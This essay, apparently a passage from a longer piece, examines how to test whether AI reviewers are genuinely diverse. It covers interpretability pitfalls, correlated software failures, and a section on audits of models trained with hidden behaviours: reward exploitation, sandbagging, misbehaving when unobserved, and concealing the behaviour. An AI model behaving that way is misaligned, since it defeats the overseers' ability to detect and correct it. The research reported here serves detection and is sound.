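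The developer can get a more certain negative by building one. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) describes Tracr, a tool that converts a human-readable program into a transformer, the type of network behind language models. The developer could use it to compile the earlier example, in which each reviewer applies a different limit to the same risk estimate. But according to the review, results on Tracr's networks may not carry over to naturally trained ones. In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) train more realistic networks to follow a chosen design, while preventing everything outside that design from affecting the output. A calibration study should include both Model B, which is more realistic, and the compiled model, whose label is more certain.

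### What a score on ten models is worth

Suppose a test detects 90% of the models that have separate parts (its sensitivity) and wrongly flags 10% of those that don't. If 20% of claims of internal diversity are true, then out of 100 claims the test will flag 18 of the 20 true ones and 8 of the 80 false ones. A positive result is therefore right in 18 cases out of 26, or 69%. If only 5% of claims were true, it would be right 32% of the time.

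A positive result from a second test with the same error rates would raise the 69% to 95% if the two tests make their mistakes independently. But two tests, like two reviewers, can make the same mistakes, for example when both react to the insurer's vocabulary.

The tester also has to estimate the 90% and 10% figures from calibration models. If a test gives the right verdict on nine of ten models, its true accuracy could be anywhere from about 55% to nearly 100% (a 95% interval). This score also combines false positives with false negatives. If five of the ten models are negatives and the test flags none of them, its false-positive rate could still be as high as 45%. At that rate, a positive result would be right at most 36% of the time when 20% of claims are true. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 10%, the tester needs 29 negatives with no false positives. Twenty-nine copies of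 B from the same training recipe would count as fewer than 29 separate models, just as many rewordings of one question count as fewer separate questions.

Testing each model on too few prompts causes similar errors. Researchers commonly estimate how well a part of a network does its job on a batch of prompts, then accept the claim that it works if the estimate exceeds a threshold. In a study by He and colleagues, when the true score was half a percentage point below the threshold, this method still accepted the claim 38% of the time with 100 prompts and 16% of the time with 2,000. Their own method keeps adding trials until the evidence is strong enough, and it accepted none of these false claims in 3,600 audits of language models.

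### Tools that find structure that isn't there

Much of the evidence for separate representations comes from probes, small classifiers that learn to read a property from a network's activations. But a probe can also learn the task itself instead of reading the property from the activations. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, showed this with probes that identified parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. They then gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and trained the same probes on those labels. The labels have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can learn them only by memorising which word has which label.

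| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Same network, 10 hidden units instead of 1,000 | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

Hewitt and Liang call the difference selectivity. The first two probes are almost equally accurate, but the neural network could have reached most of its accuracy by memorising words. Making the network much smaller raised its selectivity and barely reduced its accuracy. Dropout, then the most popular way to restrain such probes, did not reliably raise selectivity.

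Researchers have since adapted the control to other shortcuts. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which internal states from a chain of reasoning will recover the right answer when copied into another run. Earlier states do so more often, so a probe could score well from a state's position alone. Shuffling the labels among states at the same position keeps that cue and removes all others. All 50 probes scored higher than their shuffled versions, by an average of 0.284 in one model and 0.263 in another, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. If the insurer had reviewed mostly chemical plants and the engineer mostly hospitals, a tester could likewise shuffle the reviewers' names within each type of site.

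Low selectivity can be misleading too. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probe that scored 74.48% on randomly assigned parts of speech, although the paper's other tests suggested that the probe was learning little by itself. The paper questions the assumption that activations cannot contain the information needed for a random labelling. Activations that identify each word do contain it, so the score is not due to the probe alone.

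Sparse autoencoders have a similar weakness. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on language models whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. A language model described what activated each feature, and the researchers scored how well the descriptions predicted the features' activations on other text. In many settings, the random networks scored about as well as the trained ones. Scores were near chance in a control that kept the trained weights but replaced each token's input with fresh noise. A feature with a convincing description may therefore reflect patterns in the text that even a random network would preserve.

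However, features in later layers of the trained networks responded to a wider range of tokens, while those in random networks mostly still responded to only one or a few. Heap and colleagues recommend routinely using random networks as a baseline and measuring how abstract the features are. The society-of-thought study would benefit from such a baseline, because labelling the features of a randomised copy of its network would show how many personality and expertise labels the text alone can produce.

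Interventions can also mislead, although they seem safer because they change behaviour. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) explains how copying activations along one direction from one run to another can change behaviour through a mechanism the model doesn't normally use. Suppose a network has two activations. The first is 2 for the insurer and 0 for the engineer, but nothing later in the network uses it. The second can change the verdict, but it is always 0 in normal use. A tester copies the insurer's value along the diagonal between the two activations into the engineer's run. The insurer's activations, (2, 0), have the component (1, 1) along that diagonal, so the engineer's activations change from (0, 0) to (1, 1). The verdict changes because the second activation is now 1, so the network appears to store the insurer's viewpoint along the diagonal.

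A tester can catch this by copying each activation separately, which in this example changes nothing, and by checking whether the intervention produces values that never occur normally. Ablation needs a similar check. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports that setting a group of neurons to zero led to completely different conclusions about them than replacing their values with values from other inputs. A double dissociation between the insurer and the engineer would be more convincing if it appeared with both methods.

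### Audits of planted behaviour

Auditing games are designed much like the calibration study. One group trains a hidden property into a model, and other teams try to find it without knowing what it is. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025), three of four teams discovered the model's hidden objective, which was to exploit the system that scored its answers. In a later game, none of ten detection methods reliably identified models that were deliberately underperforming.

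In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human teams with an AI investigator so that they could repeat the game many times. They trained each of 56 models to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers, and not to confess to it. The investigator examined a model, made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour, and succeeded if any guess was right. It succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary conversation alone and 58.0% with the best tool, which used another model to write many varied passages for the examined model to continue. Tools that read or changed activations did worse than the best prompting tools.

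The success rate also depended on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. It averaged 51.3% across tools for the easiest group of models, which had learned the behaviour from documents describing it. For the hardest group, which had learned from demonstrations and had been trained more strongly against confessing, it averaged 22.2%, and nine of the twelve added tools did worse than conversation alone. A test that works on model A's adapters could therefore fail on viewpoints that arose during ordinary training. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that planted behaviours may be easier to find than ones that emerge more diffusely.

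Every model in AuditBench has a planted behaviour, so these success rates resemble sensitivities and don't show how often an investigator would report a hidden behaviour in a clean model. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) trained five models to misbehave only when the system prompt indicated that nobody would review the answers, and five controls without this planted behaviour. Ten kinds of prompting attack drew bad behaviour from both groups at indistinguishable rates.

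The researchers then trained each model briefly on blatant examples of the behaviour, updating only 5% of its parameters. In all five pairs, the model with the hidden behaviour adopted it more strongly than its control. The difference disappeared when they updated too many or too few parameters. They also tried the method on AuditBench, but used only seven of its models, selected by how clearly each showed its supposed behaviour. Models labelled as having a behaviour also need to be checked to confirm that they have it.

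Kane and colleagues did not compare their method with others in a realistic audit. Applied to the review panel, their method might reveal an insurer's way of judging that prompts had failed to bring out. But a model could learn the insurer's judgements quickly whether or not it had a separate part for them, so the speed of learning would not distinguish A from B.

### Asking the model itself

A manager might ask the model whether its reviewers think separately. Researchers can check such answers about a model's own workings by planting something in its activations. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Jack Lindsey added the pattern for a concept to a model's activations on some trials and nothing on others, then asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. Claude models sometimes detected the injection and sometimes named the concept. One described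 the injection as "overly intense", which Lindsey thinks may be embellishment.

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment with large open models and found that the models could detect that something was unusual but could not reliably identify what it was. Their wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete words such as "apple".

In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) added trials in which the prompt pushed the model towards a concept but no one edited its activations. Four open models often reported an injection on these trials too, even when instructed to distinguish the two cases. They seem to have detected something unusual without identifying its source.

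Singh and colleagues also re-examined experiments in which models predicted labels that researchers had calculated from the models' own activations. Simple classifiers that saw only the input did at least as well as the models, so the models could have succeeded without access to their own internal states. This suggests that the manager could have another model read the five reviews and describe how they were produced. If that description is as accurate as the reviewing model's, the reviewing model's own account adds no information.

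Training can make self-reports more useful. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) planted known behaviours in hundreds of copies of a model, then trained a single adapter that made each copy describe its own behaviour. The AuditBench investigator succeeded 59% of the time with this adapter and 53% of the time with the next-best tool they compared. The advantage may be smaller, because Sheshadri and colleagues report 58.0% for their best prompting tool.

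Two of the results are discouraging for questions about structure. On a reconstruction of the model from the 2025 auditing game, the adapter brought out 16 of 52 behaviours but never the hidden objective that connected them. The manager wants to know whether the five reviewers' behaviours have such a common source.

The adapter also raises many false alarms. It produced claims of deliberate underperformance in 33.0% of responses from two models that did underperform deliberately, and in 15.8% of responses from similar models that didn't. If a manager thought there was a 20% chance that a model was underperforming deliberately, one response containing this claim would raise that estimate only to 34%. A developer could use the same method to train an adapter on many versions of A and B, so that it reports whether their viewpoints have separate parts. But if B's label is uncertain, some of the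 labels used to train the adapter might be wrong.

### Several explanations that fit one network

Better controls and larger samples can correct most of these faults. A harder problem is that many explanations can fit the same network, even when researchers can examine every unit. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They tested every possible circuit, meaning a subset of the network's units and connections, and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly on their own. On average, each circuit had about 536 consistent interpretations as a sequence of logical steps.

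They also worked in the other direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and looking for parts of the network that behaved like each algorithm's steps. Both algorithms fitted perfectly, and there were 159 ways to place them in the network.

This matters for internal diversity because explanations can disagree about how many parts a network has. XOR can be written as "at least one input is true, but not both" or as "the first and not the second, or the second and not the first". Only the second version has a separate part for each case. If both fit a network equally well, we can't tell from the usual criteria whether the network has separate parts.

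The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. The number fell when the network had to learn several tasks at once, which gives some hope for language models. But *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) offers a proof that several circuits with little overlap can reproduce the same behaviour in a large language model. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found such circuits in models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. When the inputs changed but the task didn't, the search returned circuits that looked different but did the same job, which the paper calls phantom specialisation.

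A tester could easily make this mistake with the review panel. The insurer's reviews and the engineer's reviews use different words, so a search might return two circuits for one process. To check, the tester can use the insurer's circuit to produce the engineer's verdicts. If it works as well as the engineer's own circuit, the two circuits are not evidence of separate viewpoints. The tester can't assume the result, because *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) found that circuits from different reasonable analyses were not interchangeable. Plans the model is confident about may make better test cases, since *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* found fewer alternative circuits when models were sure of their answers.

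Méloux and colleagues discuss several replies. In their experiments, choosing the simplest explanation still left more than one. Stricter criteria might help, such as requiring an explanation to account for the parts of the network it leaves out. A more pragmatic reply is that an explanation doesn't have to be unique if it predicts what the network will do and lets people control it. Wu and colleagues defended their method this way after *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* questioned such interventions. Physics also has theories that describe the world differently but predict the same results.

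He and colleagues show how much a tester can establish without a unique explanation. They registered 223 claims about seven language models before testing them, and confirmed 220. Most of the claims were that some small set of components is enough to carry an answer. They also confirmed in five models that refusals depended on a single direction, using only 120 to 200 trials per model. Removing that direction reduced the refusal rate for harmful requests from 65–91% to at most 1.4%. Showing that no smaller set of components was enough took many more trials. Ruling out every pair of components took between 100,000 and 300,000 trials per model.

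A negative label is harder to establish than a positive one, because the tester can show that B has a separate part for the insurer by finding one, but can show that it has none only by ruling out every candidate, including combinations nobody has thought of. Instead of relying on B's label, the tester can register a prediction that removing a particular component will spoil the insurer's verdicts on new plans but not the engineer's. If the prediction holds, B has that much separate structure, even though the developer trained it as a negative. But B might still be one process with two settings or two processes with much in common. If both descriptions predict the same result for every intervention the tester can make, testing can't decide between them.

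## Why shared weaknesses stay hidden until something fails

A tester may never come across a plan that would distinguish a genuinely diverse panel from a uniform one, even if one exists. Both panels approve a sound plan and reject one whose flaw every reviewer recognises, so only plans that some reviewer gets wrong can reveal a difference, and competent reviewers get few plans wrong. The plans available for testing are also based on flaws that people have already found, which leaves out unnoticed flaws and those of plants that nobody has built.

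Suppose a manager tests five reviewers on 200 flawed plans, and each reviewer misses one flaw in a thousand. If the five always err together, the chance that none of them misses a flaw is 82% (0.999²⁰⁰). If they err independently, each plan gives five separate chances of a mistake, and the chance of a perfect record falls to 37% (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). A perfect record is therefore about twice as likely when the reviewers share the same weaknesses, although the manager might well take it as a sign that their diversity is working.

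### How many tests a small number needs

If a system fails on each input with probability p, the chance of at least one failure in n tests is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* (Butler and Finelli, 1991) starts from this formula. A tester who has seen no failures in n tests can use it to find a 95% upper bound on p by solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the bound is approximately 3/n.

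If two reviewers never miss the same flaw in 200 plans, the manager can conclude only that they do so in less than about 1.5% of plans. To show that the rate is below one in a million, the manager would need about three million plans without a shared miss, all representative of those the reviewers will see in use.

If two reviewers each make no mistakes on 3,000 plans, the test shows only that they fail together on fewer than about one plan in a thousand. This would be just as true if the second reviewer were a copy of the first. Each reviewer's own error rate is also below about one in a thousand, and multiplying the two rates gives one in a million, but only if the reviewers fail independently. Without that assumption, showing a joint failure rate below one in a million would take about a thousand times as many plans.

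### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

Software engineers faced this problem long before language models. In N-version programming, several teams write programs from the same specification, and a vote among the programs overrides any one program's mistakes. Supporters of the method expected it to be very reliable because they assumed the programs would fail independently. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

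Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities independently write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program first had to pass 200 random tests, which were different for each program so that they would not filter out the faults many programs shared. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

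Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. Yet more than one program failed on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed on two of those. If the programs had failed independently, more than one would have failed on about 127 inputs, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?*. The excess was 100.51 standard deviations, and 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% level.

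A test of ordinary size would probably have missed the joint failures. They occurred on about 0.13% of inputs, so a tester who ran all 27 programs on 200 random inputs would have had a 78% chance of seeing none. Even the worst program, which failed on 9,656 of the million inputs, would have had a 14% chance of passing all 200.

Some of the shared faults were mistakes in geometry. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is 0° or 180°, and more than one programmer forgot the second case. This caused one program to fail 231 times and another 37 times, and whenever the second failed, so did the first. In their early analysis, Knight and Leveson found that every common fault involved programs from both universities, so separating the students had not prevented them from making the same mistakes.

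### The critics and the reply

Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming at UCLA, and three of his former students objected strongly. They argued that the programs were small, the testing was inadequate, the students who wrote them had followed no common development method, and experiments at UCLA had produced different results.

*A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990) argues that the UCLA experiments had not tested for independence. One of them had counted identical faults, but programs can fail on the same inputs because of different faults. The failure rates that the UCLA studies did report were higher than Knight and Leveson's, so poor programming didn't explain Knight and Leveson's result. A NASA-led group had meanwhile reached the same conclusion as Knight and Leveson using 20 programs from four universities. To defend their use of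 students, Knight and Leveson pointed to a participant with more than ten years of professional experience, whose program failed on some of the same inputs as a program by a student with none.

This convincingly defends their claim, which was only that these programs did not fail independently. It doesn't show that better methods make no difference. *Review of Software Design Diversity* (Bishop, 1995) reports that, on average, a vote of three programs failed only four times less often than a single program in the NASA experiment, but about 13 times less often in a later experiment with stricter rules for resolving questions and much more testing. The critics were therefore partly right that a better process reduces shared faults, although joint failures still limited what voting could achieve.

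Bishop also suggests that the launch problem may be something of a worst case, because its design hides many errors. The review panel's verdicts could hide errors too. Suppose every test plan has the pump flaw, and nine in ten also have a second flaw that every reviewer recognises. A reviewer that misses the pump flaw still rejects the plans with the second flaw, so its verdict is wrong only on the remaining tenth. If two reviewers each miss the pump flaw 10% of the time, independently, each gives a wrong verdict on 1% of plans. Both are wrong on 0.1%, ten times the 0.01% expected if their verdicts were independent. The manager can avoid this distortion by asking for a separate judgement on each part of the plan.

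### Difficulty alone is enough

The year before Knight and Leveson's paper, David Eckhardt and Larry Lee showed why programs may fail together even if their programmers never communicate. Bishop explains that this happens if mistakes are more likely on some inputs than on others. The same mathematics applies to repeated runs of one model, where the variance of p(x) produces the excess joint errors.

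Suppose 2% of inputs are difficult. Each program fails on half of the difficult inputs, independently of the other programs, and never fails on an easy one.

| Event | If failures were independent overall | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| One given program fails | 1% | 1% |
| Two given programs both fail | 0.01% | 0.5% |
| At least two of three fail | 0.03% | 1% |
| All three fail | 0.0001% | 0.25% |

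Two programs fail together 50 times as often as independence predicts, and a majority vote of three fails exactly as often as a single program. Knight and Leveson mention a stricter rule, used in a Swedish railway system that turned its signals red whenever its two programs disagreed. The manager could likewise hold back any plan that even one reviewer objects to. With three reviewers like these programs, a flaw would then get through 0.25% of the time instead of 1%, but there would be more false alarms.

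In this model, the factor of 50 is 1 divided by the share of difficult inputs. If only two inputs in 100,000 are difficult, two programs fail together 50,000 times as often as predicted. The joint failure rate is then five in a million, so a tester needs about 600,000 tests for a 95% chance of seeing at least one joint failure. The rarer the difficult inputs are, the further the independence estimate is from the truth and the harder the error is to discover.

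These programs would show no dependence when compared with a baseline that accounts for difficulty, like those Jo and colleagues examine. They would still fail together 50 times as often as expected from their separate failure rates.

Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller later extended the theory to programs that find different inputs difficult. If p_A(x) and p_B(x) are the chances that programs A and B fail on input x, then

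E[p_A p_B] = E[p_A] E[p_B] + Cov(p_A, p_B).

The covariance is positive if the same inputs are difficult for both, but it can also be negative. If A's difficult 2% and B's difficult 2% do not overlap, the two never fail together, which is better than if their failures were independent. This gives designers a reason to make components different, provided that the difference changes which inputs are difficult.

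### Where testing runs out

For aircraft controls and other life-critical software, the acceptable chance of failure is around 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁹ for a flight of one to ten hours. Butler and Finelli calculate that a system with a 10⁻⁹ chance of failing in ten hours would run for more than a million years on average before its first failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years.

Assuming that programs fail independently can make a system look far more reliable than it is. Suppose three programs run once a second, each with a one-in-a-million chance of failing per run. If they fail independently, the chance that a majority fails at some point in an hour is about 10⁻⁸. Butler and Finelli show that without that assumption, the chance could be anything from zero to about 10⁻².

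Testing independence separately doesn't help, because the joint failures are themselves what has to be rare. If E₁, E₂ and E₃ are the events that each program fails on a given run, the chance that at least two fail is

P(E₁ and E₂) + P(E₁ and E₃) + P(E₂ and E₃) − 2P(E₁ and E₂ and E₃).

No pair can fail together more often than the whole system fails, so every pair's joint failure rate must be no higher than the system's target failure rate. Measuring a rate that low requires the same impossible amount of testing as before.

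Extrapolating from shorter tests can dangerously overstate reliability. In one of Butler and Finelli's examples, each program fails once in 100,000 hours, so independent programs would fail together about once in ten billion hours. If joint failures actually occurred once in ten million hours, a tester who ran the programs for 100 years would still have about a 92% chance of seeing none, and might then conclude that the system is several hundred times more reliable than it is.

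Experiments can therefore refute independence at very high reliability but never establish it. Butler and Finelli's argument applies when the company wants a joint miss rate such as one in a million and has only a few hundred plans, but not when the target is more modest. If the manager can accept that two reviewers jointly miss 1% of flaws, about 300 representative flawed plans with no joint miss would be enough to show that the reviewers meet that target.

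### The same experiment with AI programmers

Language models make it easy to produce many versions of a program, which has revived interest in N-version programming. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment using the original specification. They made 69 attempts with different combinations of five coding tools, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the resulting programs passed 200 acceptance tests.

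On a million random inputs, 27 of the 48 programs never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, when we would expect about 115 if they failed independently. Of the 210 pairs in which both programs failed at least once, 121 failed on exactly the same inputs, and in 81 of those the two programs were written in different languages. The most common mistake was in finding the smallest circle that contains three points. Many programs computed the circle that passes through all three, which is larger than necessary if the points form a triangle with an obtuse angle.

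Ron and colleagues nevertheless conclude that voting is useful. Single programs failed on 387 inputs on average and groups of three on 131, and 68% of the groups never failed. However, one program had 10,469 failures, more than half of the total. Without it, the average for single programs would be about 173, so much of voting's apparent advantage comes from outvoting one bad program. No group failed on more than 419 inputs, and the average of 131 is what we would expect if about 18 of the 48 programs failed on the same 419. Voting worked well against a mistake that only one program made, but it did not help a group in which two members made the same common mistake.

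*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) covers a wider range of tasks. Twelve models wrote programs for 224 competition problems, and the researchers discarded any program that failed basic tests. The remaining programs solved a problem completely 88% of the time on average, and groups of five using a majority vote did so 91% of the time. That gain was only 44% of what independent failures would have produced, and the figure fell to 24% when all five programs came from the same model. Varying the prompts hardly mattered (44%, compared with 42% with identical prompts).

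Nogueira and colleagues also report that shared failure was stronger on edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum permitted size. They measured how many standard deviations shared failure was above the level expected if failures were independent, and this rose from 2.04 on ordinary tests to 3.39 on edge cases. But this measure grows with the number of tests even if the correlation stays the same, and each problem had about 21 edge cases and only ten ordinary tests. The larger number of tests alone would raise 2.04 to about 3.0, so the evidence that edge cases make failures more alike is weaker than it looks. Their baseline also treats all tests within each category as equally difficult, so some of the dependence on both kinds of test probably reflects differences in difficulty.

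The faults they found by manual inspection are more worrying for anyone who measures diversity by failures. On one problem, 34 partly correct programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most of them made the same mistake of relying on overall quantities, such as the size of a grid, and ignoring how its contents were arranged. A tester who compared only the lists of failed tests would have concluded that these programs had many different weaknesses.

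### Weaknesses that wait for a trigger

Farming provides the classic example of hidden uniformity. In 1970, American farmers were growing many maize hybrids, but most carried the same type of cytoplasm, the part of the cell outside the nucleus. Seed companies used this type because it made the plants' pollen sterile, so they didn't have to remove the tassels by hand. That summer, a new strain of the fungus that causes southern corn leaf blight spread across the country. Plants with this cytoplasm were especially vulnerable, and the United States lost roughly 15% of its maize crop.

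Comparing the hybrids' height, yield or ripening time in earlier years would have shown real differences, but none of these protected the crop because they were unrelated to what the fungus attacked. A field trial could have revealed the weakness only if it had included the new strain. But the seed companies' breeding records showed which hybrids shared the cytoplasm.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) makes a similar claim about language models as forecasters. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro estimated the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.771. Spiro gives the effective number of forecasters as about 1.3, but the usual formula gives 3/(1 + 2 × 0.771), or about 1.18.

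Even an effective number of 1.18 may make the models look more alike than they are. Spiro defines the error as the forecast minus the outcome, with 1 for an event that happened and 0 for one that didn't, so every forecaster's error includes the part of the outcome that nobody could have predicted. If two forecasters gave every event a 50% chance, their errors would correlate perfectly, however different their reasons. The effective number still shows how little averaging the three models would help, but it doesn't measure how similar their reasoning is.

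Spiro describes the result as a monoculture "built but not yet activated". The evidence for "not yet activated" comes from 179 questions that were open on the forecasting site Metaculus both before and after ChatGPT launched. Human forecasts moved towards the models' answers, but no more than we would expect if people were moving towards the truth. The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an influence of the size it estimated, so it doesn't show that people were unaffected. The human forecasters were also much more accurate than the models, which gave them little reason to copy. If people in other settings do rely on the models, switching between providers would not protect them much from a shared error.

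### Looking for the weakness beforehand

The most direct precaution is a stress test, in which the tester chooses inputs that are likely to be difficult instead of sampling from ordinary use. In the example where two inputs in 100,000 are difficult, the two programs fail together on a quarter of those two. If the tester can produce difficult inputs on demand, ten of them give a 94% chance of seeing a joint failure. Ordinary sampling needs about 600,000 tests for similar confidence.

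The tester still has to guess where the difficulty lies, and may share the reviewers' blind spots. Knight and Leveson cite an experiment by Shimeall and Leveson in which extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that made programs fail together. They suggest that people who design tests tend to overlook the same things as people who write programs. Figures in Bishop's review also suggest that testing misses shared faults. In a German experiment on reactor software, 12 of the 104 faults came from the specification that all the teams shared. Acceptance testing removed only two of these 12 but almost all the others, so 10 of the 18 remaining faults came from the specification.

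A clean result may therefore mean that testing has removed mainly the mistakes a second reviewer would have caught anyway. Language models may also detect that a test is artificial and behave differently in it.

Testers can also inject faults. Bishop describes an experiment with reactor-protection programs in which researchers could switch known faults on one at a time. For every pair of faults, they divided the actual rate of joint failure by the rate expected if the faults were independent. Some pairs failed together far more often than expected. Others never failed together, because one program's fault always produced a 1 where it should have produced a 0, and the other's did the reverse.

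The manager could plant faults in the plans, either by moving the backup pump in a sound plan to the main pump's circuit or by adding a false statement that the two circuits are separate. This would show which reviewers notice the change and which accept the false statement. But the test only covers flaws the manager can think of, so it may miss the kind that both the manager and the whole panel would overlook.

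A third precaution is to choose reviewers whose differences should make them fail on different cases. Different names, prompts and companies are poor evidence of such differences. In Nogueira and colleagues' groups, mixing models helped more than mixing prompts did, but the members were still far from independent. Engineers who protect nuclear reactors rely on larger differences, and may combine a concrete containment building with control rods and borated water. Knight and Leveson likewise note that hardware designers look for ways components could fail together, then change the design to remove them. For the safety plan, this would mean pairing a language model with a program that traces every pump to its power supply on the wiring diagram. The program might make many mistakes, but there would be no reason to expect them on the same plans as the model's.

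Records of how each component was made can reveal a shared weakness before anything triggers it, as breeding records could have done for the maize. For language models, these records would include the base model, the sources of training data, any other model whose outputs the model learned from, and the post-training. Kim, Garg and colleagues found that related models share more errors, but two models with no publicly stated connection also made matching errors, which suggests that public records can omit relevant information. Separate origins are also weak evidence that components will fail differently. The students at Virginia and Irvine had never worked together, yet their programs failed on some of the same inputs.

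### Acting without proof

None of these precautions can show that two reviewers fail together on fewer than one plan in a million. The manager still has to decide how much to spend on diversity, and direct evidence might not come until there is an accident.

The case for acting early depends on how much a joint failure would cost. Suppose the company reviews 1,000 flawed plans a year, each of two reviewers misses one flaw in a thousand, and a flaw missed by both costs $10 million. If the reviewers miss flaws independently, the expected loss is $10,000 a year. If they always miss the same flaws, it is $10 million. Even if the manager thinks there is only a 5% chance that they always miss the same flaws, the expected loss is about $510,000 a year. A third reviewer that caught half of the shared misses would be worth about $250,000 a year, even though nobody has observed a joint failure. The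 manager should raise the 5% estimate if records show that both reviewers come from the same base model, or if both fail the same stress test.

The calculation depends on the unproven assumption that the third reviewer would catch half of the shared misses, and the money might do more good elsewhere. Knight and Leveson complained that only one of the university experiments had compared N-version programming with alternatives such as more sophisticated testing. The most reliable pair of models that Nogueira and colleagues combined scored 0.97, while the better of the two scored 0.98 alone. Additional reviewers also raise false alarms, and a company that believes they are independent may cut back on inspections that would have caught the flaw.

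These objections are strongest when the added diversity is only a new vendor or persona, with no particular reason to expect it to catch what the others miss. They are weaker when the buyer can name the shared mistake and explain how the new component avoids it, because a modest number of injected faults can test that explanation. The program that reads the wiring diagram meets this standard, and running it on fifty plans with a hidden shared circuit would show whether it works. Even if it catches all fifty, the manager should not multiply its error rate by the language model's and use the result in the safety case.
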